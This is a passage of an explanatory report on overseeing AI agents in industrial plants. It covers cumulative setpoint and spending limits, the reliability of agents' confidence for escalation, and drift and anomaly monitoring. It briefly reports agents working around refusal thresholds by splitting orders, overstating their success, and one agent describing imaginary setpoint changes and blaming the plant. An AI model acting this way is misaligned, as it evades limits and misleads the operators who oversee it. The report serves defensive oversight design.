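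This can happen without intent to avoid review. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may chain actions in unexpected ways that turn minor errors into major problems. IMDA describes an agent that invents a stock figure, causing later steps to reorder far too much. Agents may also learn to work around a threshold, much as Joo and Kim's agents learned their limits from refusals. If the system refuses an order for €12,000, an agent pursuing its goal might place three orders for €4,000 each.

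Defenders of the stakes view reply that the plant should also limit the total. IMDA and the Australian Signals Directorate both recommend rate limits, but neither gives hourly or per-shift values. Three limits would cover different patterns at the reactor. The values here are invented.

| Cumulative limit | Value | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest setpoint in the last 8 hours | 2 °C | A rapid climb in small steps |
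| Total movement in both directions in the last 8 hours | 6 °C | Repeated raising and lowering |
| Distance from the last setpoint that a person approved | 3 °C | A slow climb over several days |

If the agent starts at 110 °C and raises the setpoint by 0.5 °C at a time, the fifth increase within eight hours would exceed the 2 °C limit and go to an operator. If it alternately raises and lowers the setpoint by 0.5 °C, the thirteenth change would exceed the limit on total movement.

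The eight hours should be a moving window. If the count restarted at the 14:00 shift change, the agent could raise the temperature by 2 °C just before it and another 2 °C just after. A moving window still allows a rise of about 2 °C every eight hours, enough to reach 120 °C in less than two days. The third limit prevents this because it doesn't reset over time.

The limits should also apply to the total change to the reactor, whichever agents make it. If two agents can adjust the same reactor and each has its own allowance of 2 °C, together they can change its temperature by 4 °C. The same problem arises when an agent creates sub-agents to do parts of its work.

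Spending limits work in a similar way. With a cap of €10,000 a shift, the third €4,000 order would need approval. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company described in IMDA's framework, uses a spending limit for an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside the limits, so the director doesn't have to review each payment.

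Cumulative limits can delay justified adjustments, such as a 5 °C change after a sudden shift in the weather. The plant can reduce these delays by allowing more movement in the safer direction, if there is one.

Maintenance needs a limit on a different total, the accumulated delay. Postponing a bearing inspection by a week is a small, reversible decision, but after 12 postponements the inspection is almost three months late. A limit on the total delay would require human review well before that.

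The stakes of some actions can't sensibly be added together. An agent might switch off a backup pump, raise the feed rate and postpone an inspection, each of which is safe alone but may be dangerous in combination. A rule monitor like Ferrando's could block that sequence only if an engineer had anticipated it.

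## Can an agent's own confidence be relied on?

An agent that asked for help at the right moments could catch dangerous combinations of actions that no engineer had anticipated. But this works only if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Supporters of self-escalation believe agents meet this condition, or could with better training. Defenders of the stakes view doubt it, and would never let an agent's confidence exempt a decision from review.

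### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the decisions it gives 90% confidence are right. It discriminates well if its wrong decisions get lower confidence than its right ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect discrimination, while confidence assigned at random gives about 0.5.

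The three invented agents below each make 200 adjustments, get eight wrong, and ask for review when their confidence is below 90%.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Calibrated? | AUROC | Reviews | Errors among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% on all 200 (8 errors) | Yes | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 99% on 180 (2 errors), 95% on 20 (6 errors) | No | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 99% on 180 (2 errors), 70% on 20 (6 errors) | Yes | 0.84 | 20 | 6 |

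Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless as a trigger because any cut-off would send either all 200 adjustments for human review or none. Agent B is less confident about the 20 adjustments that contain most of its errors, but its confidence in them is still above the cut-off, so it doesn't request review. Raising the cut-off to 97% would produce the same 20 reviews as Agent C. Discrimination therefore matters most for a trigger, but calibration also matters if someone chooses a cut-off such as 90% in advance, because B's 95% confidence implies one error in those 20 adjustments when there were six.

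Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. If past outcomes show that Agent B is right 70% of the time when it states 95%, software can replace the 95% with 70%. After this kind of correction, Wu's fault-diagnosis system was right close to 90% of the time when its confidence was 90%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' confidence scores are useful for ranking but need recalibration before anyone reads them as probabilities. Recalibration can't help Agent A, which gives every decision the same score.

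### Predicted and actual success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 software tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, which require changes to an average of about four files. A second agent built on the same model examined each finished solution and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
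|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

All three models overestimated their success rates by at least 34 percentage points, and none could tell good solutions from bad ones much better than chance. Recalibration cut GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 42 points to one. But it didn't change how the model's solutions ranked by confidence, so the model remained poor at identifying its failures.

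Asking the second agent to look for bugs helped somewhat. The share of failed solutions that it rated at least 70% likely to work fell from 72% to 45%. Agreement between models was a poor substitute for checking. Before work started, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

An agent's confidence may not become more reliable as it works. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models, after every tool call on 499 software tasks, to estimate their chance of success. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they progressed. Only four models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than after the first step. On 1,140 single-step coding tasks, however, most models tested told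 success from failure better than chance.

Small models may overestimate their success more than large ones do. This matters to plants because, as Joo and Kim point out, companies that keep plant data in their own networks sometimes build agents on models that run on site. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting them. On 100 tasks, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 percentage points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 and 38. On 89 harder tasks, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. For one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

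We can infer little from these gaps about how overconfident a good plant agent would be. If an agent is right 96% of the time, its average confidence can't be more than four points too high. The weak discrimination is more worrying, because an agent that rarely makes mistakes may still be unable to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence as a trigger for escalation. The researchers wrote 400 synthetic healthcare cases and used 320 to test five small models, which had to answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate. Even when instructed to watch for danger signs, the models missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations. The models' average confidence was between 83% and 95% and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. The researchers used the other 80 cases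 to tune a rule that escalated on confidence alone, but the best version changed none of the models' decisions. One author set the correct answers without review by clinicians, so the exact rates are less informative than the failure of the confidence rule.

### Industrial tests

The most favourable industrial result comes from *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* by McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026), who tested 12 models on a simulated espresso machine with nine possible faults. They measured uncertainty by how much a model's first diagnosis varied when they repeated the question. When it varied a lot, 20.7% of runs ended without a correct diagnosis after ten turns, compared with 3.3% when it varied little. The measure predicted failed runs with an AUROC of 0.82.

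The score of 0.82 may overstate how well the method works for an owner, who needs to tell one agent's good decisions from its bad ones. Nearly all the failed runs came from the three weakest models, so the score may partly reflect how well the method tells weak models from strong ones.

The same study's second signal was a separate model's rating of how sound the agent's explanation was, made without knowing the fault. This rating also identified correct diagnoses with an AUROC of 0.82. When software made the agent try again after a low rating, the accuracy of one model's first submitted diagnosis rose from 32% to 65%. Neither signal uses the agent's stated confidence, so the results support using uncertainty to trigger human review more than they support asking the agent how sure it is.

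Tests on real industrial images were less encouraging. *InSituMeasure* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 2,922 gauge-reading tasks from industrial sites. The best model got both the value and the unit right only 25.7% of the time. Models often gave confident readings even when something blocked the gauge or the image didn't contain enough information. For oil-level gauges, some answers were stray words such as "STOP". An agent that reads gauges this way could pass a wrong value to the next step without flagging it as uncertain.

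### What weakens the signal

**Unfamiliar or contradictory inputs** should make an agent less confident, but often don't. Two of the small models that Zheng and colleagues tested chose an acceptable action in 91% of straightforward cases. When the cases contained contradictory information, one fell to 12% and the other to zero. In a plant, such a contradiction might be two temperature sensors that disagree. Suvarna and colleagues found a similar effect on their harder tasks, where predicted success fell by less than actual success.

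An agent may also be slow to doubt a conclusion it has already reached. Kim's chemical-plant tests showed this reluctance, though they didn't measure stated confidence. Language models told to weigh both sources missed 55% of the specialist program's correct corrections, and 73% when the prompt also reminded them of their earlier diagnosis. It is probably better to ask for an agent's confidence before it commits to an action, or to ask a fresh copy that hasn't seen the first answer.

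**Training that rewards confident answers** is another cause. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who guess in an exam. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns zero, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the reward models used in training often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes overconfidence worse.

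Different rewards can reverse this. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a scoring rule that penalises a model by the square of the gap between its confidence and the outcome:

> penalty = (confidence − outcome)²

One method trains a model with a penalty equal to the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 70% of the time, its average penalty is 0.27 when it states 95% confidence and 0.21 when it states 70%, so it does better by stating its confidence accurately. The method substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, including on kinds of question outside its training. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead trains a separate program to judge an agent's whole run, and reports consistent gains in both calibration and discrimination, the ability to tell successful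 runs from failed ones. Both results give supporters of self-escalation, in which an agent decides when to ask for human review, a reason to expect improvement. But an owner who rents a model usually can't retrain it and would have to rely on a separate program.

**Explanations that don't reflect how the agent decided** can make misplaced confidence more persuasive. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a model's written reasoning can be convincing without describing the process that produced its answer. Statements such as "I'm uncertain" have a similar weakness. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that reframing a situation can change these statements while the model's functional state stays the same.

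In live runs by Joo and Kim, between 24% and 68% of GLM-5.2's factual claims had no support in the evidence available at that turn. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant's data every turn, the range was 4% to 19%. The agent that described five imaginary setpoint changes saw twice that the setpoint hadn't moved, and blamed the plant both times.

The espresso-machine results suggest that explanations have some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that they help an observer predict what a model will do on related inputs. This makes them useful to an owner investigating a pattern of behaviour, but an operator deciding on a single action should still check that action against the plant's data.

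### Adding reviews without waiving any

The two sides can agree on a rule that uses an agent's doubt but not its confidence:

> review if a prescribed rule requires it **or** the agent asks for it

An overconfident agent can reduce the protection that prescribed review rules provide only if it can waive those reviews. Suppose the rules send 30 of the example plant's 200 daily adjustments to a person, including four of the eight errors. The agent asks about another 15, including two errors, so people review 45 adjustments containing six errors. If the agent could also waive prescribed reviews when it was confident, it might cancel 20 of the 30 and let two more errors through.

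Kaddour and colleagues found that when an agent's estimates of its success before and after a task disagreed, the more cautious one was usually right. This is weak evidence for trusting doubt over confidence, because their agents failed most tasks and a pessimistic estimate would usually have been right anyway. In a plant where 96% of decisions are sound, most doubts may be false alarms. A better reason to act on doubt is that an unnecessary review takes some of an operator's time, while wrongly skipping one could ruin a batch or injure someone.

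The owner can relax a prescribed rule after an agent review, once the record of outcomes justifies it. If the rules were permanent, the best agents would never qualify for lighter review.

A plant can also add triggers that don't depend on the agent's confidence. Zheng and colleagues built a controller that could add escalations but never cancel one. It cut missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, and nearly all the benefit came from searching the text for contradictions, missing information and danger signs. But the search caught none of the test phrases when the researchers reworded them, and its pattern for a numb arm wrongly matched "pharmacy, lot number". Checking whether two sensors disagree by more than 2 °C would probably be more dependable. *Agentic4PDM* (2026), a design for diagnosing machine faults, similarly uses checks against reference data, rather than the model's confidence,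 to limit each result's influence.

The owner should still check the agent's confidence against outcomes. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing industrial advice from language models, recommends treating calibration, coverage and the error rate among accepted cases as main results. The control system should record the agent's confidence before each action, so the agent can't revise it later.

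Showing an agent its failures may not be enough to correct its overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding jobs that each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Some models learned to decline more jobs, but all of them still overestimated their chances of success.

These checks need a lot of data. With 100 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues could only narrow the AUROC of GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence estimates before it started work to between 0.50 and 0.75, or from guessing to fairly useful. At a 4% error rate, the owner would have to check about 2,500 randomly chosen adjustments to find 100 errors.

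### A log that could settle the matter

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that its coding agent pauses to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. But the number of questions doesn't show whether the agent asked about the right decisions.

A log from a working plant could show whether an agent's confidence can be relied on. It would record which decisions the agent flagged and which ones needed correction, as judged by a reviewer who couldn't see the agent's confidence. The reviewer would also need to check a random sample of unflagged decisions.

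Suppose the example agent makes 6,000 adjustments in a month and flags 300, of which 60 need correction. Reviewers also check 570 of the 5,700 unflagged adjustments and find 18 errors, which suggests about 180 errors among all the unflagged adjustments. Flagged adjustments are then more than six times as likely to be wrong as unflagged ones, so the agent's doubt is informative. But the agent has flagged only 60 of about 240 errors, or one in four, so the plant couldn't rely on self-escalation alone.

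The comparison should also hold within each type of action. If reactor decisions went wrong more often than tank decisions, an agent that flagged every reactor change and no tank change would appear to predict its errors well, even if it couldn't tell a good reactor decision from a bad one. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates an agent's ability to predict failure from the effects of such differences in difficulty and of how far the agent has got through a task. Progress through the task matters because Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. If a plant's log showed the same result, the owner could replace the agent's confidence with a simple rule about when in a task to check.

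## How soon can monitoring detect drift and anomalous decisions?

If an agent's confidence doesn't fall when its decisions get worse, the owner has to detect the decline some other way. Detection time depends mostly on what has changed. An hourly check can reveal a new version of the agent's model within about a day. A doubling of the error rate usually takes several days to detect, and bad maintenance decisions can go unnoticed for months unless someone learns their outcomes sooner.

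### Three kinds of drift

Drift can begin in the inputs, the process or the agent. The inputs change when, for example, a supplier's raw material becomes wetter. The process changes when a heat exchanger fouls, so that the same setpoint change has a smaller effect even though the input readings look normal. The agent changes when a vendor replaces its model and the new model responds differently to the same readings. Each kind of drift needs its own detector, and delayed outcome data limits each detector differently.

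| What changes | Detector | What it compares | Effect of late outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test or population stability index | Recent readings with the baseline | It can alarm at once, but the owner can't yet tell whether the change does harm |
| Process | Drift Detection Method (DDM) or adaptive windowing (ADWIN) | Recent errors with earlier ones | It can't count an error until someone knows the outcome |
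| Agent | Replay of reference cases | Responses to the same cases at different times | It can alarm at once, but only on cases old enough to have a confirmed answer |

### Changes in the inputs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test takes each possible value of a reading and compares the share of recent readings at or below it, F₁, with the share in the baseline, F₀. The test statistic is the largest gap:

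> D = max |F₁(x) − F₀(x)|

The population stability index (PSI) sorts readings into bins, often ten. If b is the share of baseline readings in a bin and r is the share of recent ones, then:

> PSI = Σ (r − b) ln(r/b)

The population stability index (PSI) and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test can disagree. Suppose 6,000 baseline feed temperatures divide evenly among four bands, and 15%, 20%, 25% and 40% of today's 200 readings fall into those bands. The PSI is 0.13, below the common alarm level of 0.2. The KS gap is at least 0.15, which triggers an alarm because it is above the limit of 0.098 for a 5% false-alarm rate.

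In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured how often drift detectors raise an alarm when nothing has changed. Singh drew daily batches from a census dataset with 14 features for 30 days and counted the days with an alarm.

| Readings per day | Days with a false PSI alarm | Days with a false KS alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
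| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The PSI is unreliable on small batches because chance alone raises it. With ten bins and a large baseline, its average value when nothing has changed is roughly 9 divided by the number of readings. That is 0.18 for 50 readings, close to the alarm level, and 0.045 for 200. The example plant's agent makes 200 adjustments a day, so a daily PSI with one reading per adjustment would be just about usable, but an hourly one would trigger alarms almost constantly.

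Singh recommends the KS test as the default for small and moderate batches. When the shift was large, the test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift. The evidence comes from one dataset, with artificial drift in a single feature, age. Singh also reports that a stricter threshold for multiple tests cut false alarms, but the paper's detailed results show the same number of KS alarms with and without the stricter threshold.

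Plant readings taken minutes apart depend on one another, so the standard KS limit would be too narrow and cause false alarms. Even a correct alarm may reflect a harmless change. For example, the first humid week of summer changes the inputs of an agent that handles humidity well. An input alarm is therefore a better reason to check the agent's recent decisions than to suspend it.

### Changes in the process

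A fouled heat exchanger may not change the agent's inputs, so the owner has to look for signs of fouling in the agent's errors. The owner might count an adjustment as an error if the temperature measured afterwards differs from the agent's prediction by more than 0.3 °C. For other decisions, somebody has to judge the outcome. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) notes that most error-based detectors depend on such judgements, which are costly to obtain.

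DDM tracks the error rate p since the last drift. Its standard error after n decisions is s = √(p(1 − p)/n). The method stores p and s from the point where their sum was lowest, and gives two signals:

> warning if p + s ≥ p_min + 2s_min
>
> drift if p + s ≥ p_min + 3s_min

According to the review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), DDM was the first algorithm to separate a warning level from a drift level. An owner could start checking more decisions at the warning level and start an agent review at the drift level.

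Suppose the example agent's error rate rises from 4% to 8% after 2,000 decisions. If errors arrive at exactly the average rate, DDM signals drift after about 570 more decisions, or three days. If the same rise comes after 20,000 decisions, DDM takes about 1,490 more decisions, or more than a week, because it averages the new errors with a longer record of low error. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) describes this loss of sensitivity and mentions a later version that calculates the rate over fewer decisions.

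*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduces ADWIN, a method that adjusts how much history it keeps so that users don't have to guess in advance how quickly a change will happen. ADWIN adds each new result to a window and looks for a point that divides the window into two parts with clearly different averages. If it finds one, it signals drift and discards the older part. While nothing changes, the window keeps growing, which makes small changes easier to detect.

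ADWIN has mathematical bounds on false alarms and missed drift, and *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) says many regard it as the gold standard among error-based detectors. The owner still has to choose its sensitivity, and the bounds assume that results are independent, which may not be true in a plant.

Neither method can make up for late outcomes. Suppose a maintenance agent makes ten diagnoses a day and mechanics confirm each one 30 days later. If its error rate doubles from 4% to 8% after 2,000 diagnoses, DDM again needs about 570 new outcomes. The agent takes 57 days to make that many diagnoses, and the last is confirmed 30 days later, so the alarm comes about 87 days and 870 diagnoses after the change.

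Another model's judgements can stand in for some of the missing outcomes, but the gain may be small. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested this on a small language model that answered questions. The questions became harder from step 200, and the model's true error risk passed the permitted level at step 280. The method using these judgements raised an alarm at about step 500 and the comparison method at about step 530, so the delay fell from about 250 steps to 220. The false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target. An earlier measurement would often help more. For example, a plant could check a pump the day after a repair to see whether its vibration had fallen.

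### Changes in the agent

An agent that runs on a rented language model may start behaving differently even though nobody at the plant has changed it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which vendors offer models, and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to possible first tokens of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages from adjacent 24-hour windows and flagged only very large jumps.

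The researchers found 37 suspected changes, about one per endpoint every 14 months. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No vendor confirmed a specific change, although Nebius told them that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably superficial.

OpenAI's clean record in that study doesn't guarantee stability. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports running an experiment on the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. The effect under study was strong in May but absent from all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that a silent model update is the only plausible explanation, though a change in the vendor's hardware or serving software could also alter a model's output.

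*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gives weaker evidence. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. An unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently, so a single failure doesn't establish that the model changed.

Vendors can take weeks to fix their own faults. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published dates for several of its own. The first row comes from *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and the rest from *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), both by Anthropic.

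| Change | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| A bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| An instruction to write less reduced coding quality | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

These periods include the time needed to fix the problems, so detection was faster than the last column suggests. Anthropic reduced the reasoning effort deliberately and told users about it. The three changes in 2026 affected Anthropic's coding product and its kit for building agents, but not the API, the direct connection to the model. Whether a plant's agent was degraded would therefore have depended on how its engineers had built it.

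Replaying fixed reference cases is the most direct test for such changes. The plant stores past situations with the readings the agent received and the responses engineers consider acceptable. It then gives the same situations to the current agent and compares its responses with the acceptable ones. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends logging the model's identifier with every decision and replaying recorded fault scenarios at every update. The agent passes if a separate validator accepts its proposals, even if the wording has changed.

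*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also calls for a replay when the prompts, the document search or the documents change. None of these triggers covers an unannounced update, so the plant should replay the cases on a schedule as well, perhaps every night.

*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for comparing versions of an agent, the share of cases in which the type of outcome changes. Suppose a plant replays 100 cases, and the new version acts in four where the old one asked for help and asks in two where the old one acted. The statistic is then 6%. A change may be an improvement, so the owner should inspect all six cases, starting with the four in which the agent no longer asks. The owner also needs to check the size of each action, because the statistic would miss a change from raising a temperature by 0.5 °C to raising it by 5 °C, which both count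 as acting.

Some differences will be due to chance. *Chronicle* (2026) explains that a language model's output isn't exactly reproducible even at its least random setting, and that tools may return different data the second time. The plant can measure this variation by replaying the cases several times before any change. If two runs of the same version usually differ in three cases, six differences are weaker evidence of an update than if the runs usually matched.

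Stored tool results remove part of the variation. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a replay that gives a new model the tool results from past investigations and compares its conclusions with the original ones. This works less well if the new model requests a reading that the old one never took. *Chronicle* can also store the model's replies and reproduce a run exactly. That helps test a repair to the surrounding software, but it can't reveal a changed model because the replay never calls the model.

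A nightly replay can also miss a fault that affects few requests. Anthropic's routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and 16% in the worst hour. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, there would be a 45% chance that none of 100 replayed requests went there. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

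Hourly checks like the one with the letter "x" are a cheap addition, at an estimated $0.14 a year per endpoint, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach supplied the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs only the model's text. This method finds prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model alters how often each appears. In tests on 131 endpoints, it found suitable prompts for most of them. Either check can show that something has changed but not whether the agent is worse, so an alarm should start a full replay.

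### Finding an anomalous decision

All these detectors need many readings or decisions. A monitor that checks each action before it takes effect can stop a single bad one immediately, but it needs something to compare the action with, usually past actions in similar conditions.

Suppose the agent proposes to raise the reactor's setpoint by 2 °C. All its past changes, including those made during start-ups, average zero with a standard deviation of 1 °C, so a 2 °C rise looks fairly ordinary. The monitor selects the 40 past decisions with the most similar product grade, load and humidity. The changes in that group averaged 0.2 °C with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, so the proposal is nine standard deviations above the average for these conditions.

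The monitor could instead use ranks, which don't depend on the shape of the distribution. An ordinary decision has a 1 in 41 chance of being larger than all 40 similar ones. At 200 decisions a day, flagging every such case would produce about five false alarms daily. Reducing that to one a week would take 1,399 similar past decisions. A narrower definition of "similar" makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer decisions to compare against.

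Sequences of actions need different measures. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) uses features such as the length of a sequence, the variety of tools in it and the share of calls that write data. Another measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one sequence into another. If a maintenance agent normally reads the vibration, checks the stock, orders a part and books a crew, then leaving out the stock check gives an edit distance of one, but so does reading the vibration twice, which is harmless.

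*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) found a similar difficulty with its own monitor. With its two larger models, the monitor left at least 95.8% of sound runs unflagged and detected most drift. But an agent sensibly double-checking its evidence can look much like one that only appears to be making progress, since both reread data and delay an answer. The monitor can distinguish them reliably only if it has data on whether the task is finished, such as a maintenance system's record of completed repairs.

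False alarms are a serious problem when faults are rare. *SafetyDrift* (2026) compared ways to predict whether an agent's run will end in a safety violation. A language model acting as a judge detected 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs. A statistical model of how runs progress detected over 90% of violations and wrongly flagged fewer than 15% of safe runs. If an industrial agent made 200 runs a day and two were faulty, even a monitor that detected 90% of faults and had a 15% false-alarm rate would flag about 30 sound runs for every two faulty ones.

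An unusual decision may also be better than the usual one. The Yokkaichi controller, for example, moved valves in unfamiliar ways that worked better than the usual ones. But an agent that has always misread a faulty gauge will look normal whenever it does. A flag should therefore lead to a review of the decision, and if the process can't wait for the review, the plant should hold it in a safe state. If the reviewer approves the action, the plant can add it to the record so that similar actions no longer look unusual.

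### Inventory tracking over 100 turns

Some agents get worse during a single long task and may not show the usual signs of trouble. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested this in two studies.

The first used 48 mathematics problems whose details arrived over four to nine turns. Each model answered once with its own earlier replies in its context and once with only the user's messages. Keeping the replies cut GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's fell from 96% to 85%, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

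In the second study, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each worked through 30 dialogues of 100 turns. The tasks were to track a budget, stock in several warehouses, volumes in a laboratory or the milestones of a project. Every turn contained an update to the records and a question, and a program calculated the exact answer. In all three models, accuracy averaged about 0.6 over turns 1 to 5 but only about 0.1 from turn 21 onwards. It fell just as far in dialogues where the questions never became harder.

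The models did much better when the program replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state, with accuracy between 0.65 and 0.71 over turns 21 to 100. The lesson for a plant is to give an agent the current stock figure from the warehouse system at each step, so that it doesn't have to work it out from a long transcript.

GPT-4o-mini's other measurements would have reassured anyone monitoring them. Stability, the similarity of repeated replies, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Coherence, the absence of contradictions between consecutive steps, fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. Agreement between repeated answers fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but by then the model had lost most of its accuracy. A model with the wrong stock figure can reason from it consistently, so its replies become more alike even as its accuracy falls.

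Şenol also tested five detectors: CUSUM, EWMA, DDM, ADWIN and Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM. None gave dependable early warning. Accuracy began to fall at the first turn, so there was no period before the decline to use as a baseline.

The dialogues with correct summaries were an easier test because accuracy fell only when the questions became harder, as scheduled. CUSUM on accuracy detected the drop within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues for Llama-3 and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A rule based on coherence signalled in 11 of these dialogues for Llama-3 and 16 for Gemma, but it also signalled in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues without a change.

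Some of these misses occurred because the monitor couldn't alarm before turn 40, while the first scheduled change in some dialogues came at turn 34. In a later analysis without that restriction, CUSUM detected changes in 13 to 15 of 18 dialogues per model when it tracked accuracy, but in only 5 to 8 when it tracked coherence. The original ADWIN program never alarmed because it left out part of the formula, though correcting it didn't change the conclusions. Owners should therefore test every detector on recorded faults before relying on it.

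### The smallest drop a monitor can detect

Even a perfect measure of accuracy can reveal only large drops if there are few outcomes. Let p₀ be accuracy before a change, p₁ accuracy after it, W the number of outcomes in the window and m the number of streams that the monitor pools. Şenol derives the smallest drop that a threshold on average accuracy can detect:

> smallest drop = (z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √(mW)

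Here σ₀ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)), and σ₁ is the same formula with p₁ in place of p₀. The z values, from the normal distribution, are 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 for an 80% chance of detection. The table uses a starting accuracy of 0.8 and a window of 20. The last column is for a total false-alarm rate of 5% over 67 checks, one for each turn from 34 to 100.

| Streams pooled | Smallest detectable drop, one check | With 67 checks |
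|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Accuracy in a single dialogue could therefore fall from 80% to 60% without a reliable alarm. The actual detectors did worse in simulation. With one stream, they reached 80% detection within 33 turns only for drops of about 0.5, but the scheduled drops in the dialogues were between 0.1 and 0.3.

Industrial agents often produce more outcomes. The example agent is 96% accurate and has 200 confirmed outcomes a day, so the smallest detectable drop in accuracy under the formula is about four percentage points. A drop of that size would double the error rate from 4% to about 8%. With a 5% false-alarm rate at each check, daily checks would produce a false alarm about once every 20 days.

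Pooling works only if the streams change together. If six production lines use the same rented model, a bad update affects all six, and pooling makes the change easier to detect. If an exchanger fouls on one line and accuracy there falls by 0.3, the pooled average falls by only 0.05, which is too little to detect with six streams. A plant needs both a pooled monitor and one for each line.

In Şenol's tests, pooling six dialogues let CUSUM detect all three kinds of scheduled change in both Llama-3 and Gemma. Each model had only two pooled streams without a change, and one of Gemma's gave a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate is still very uncertain.

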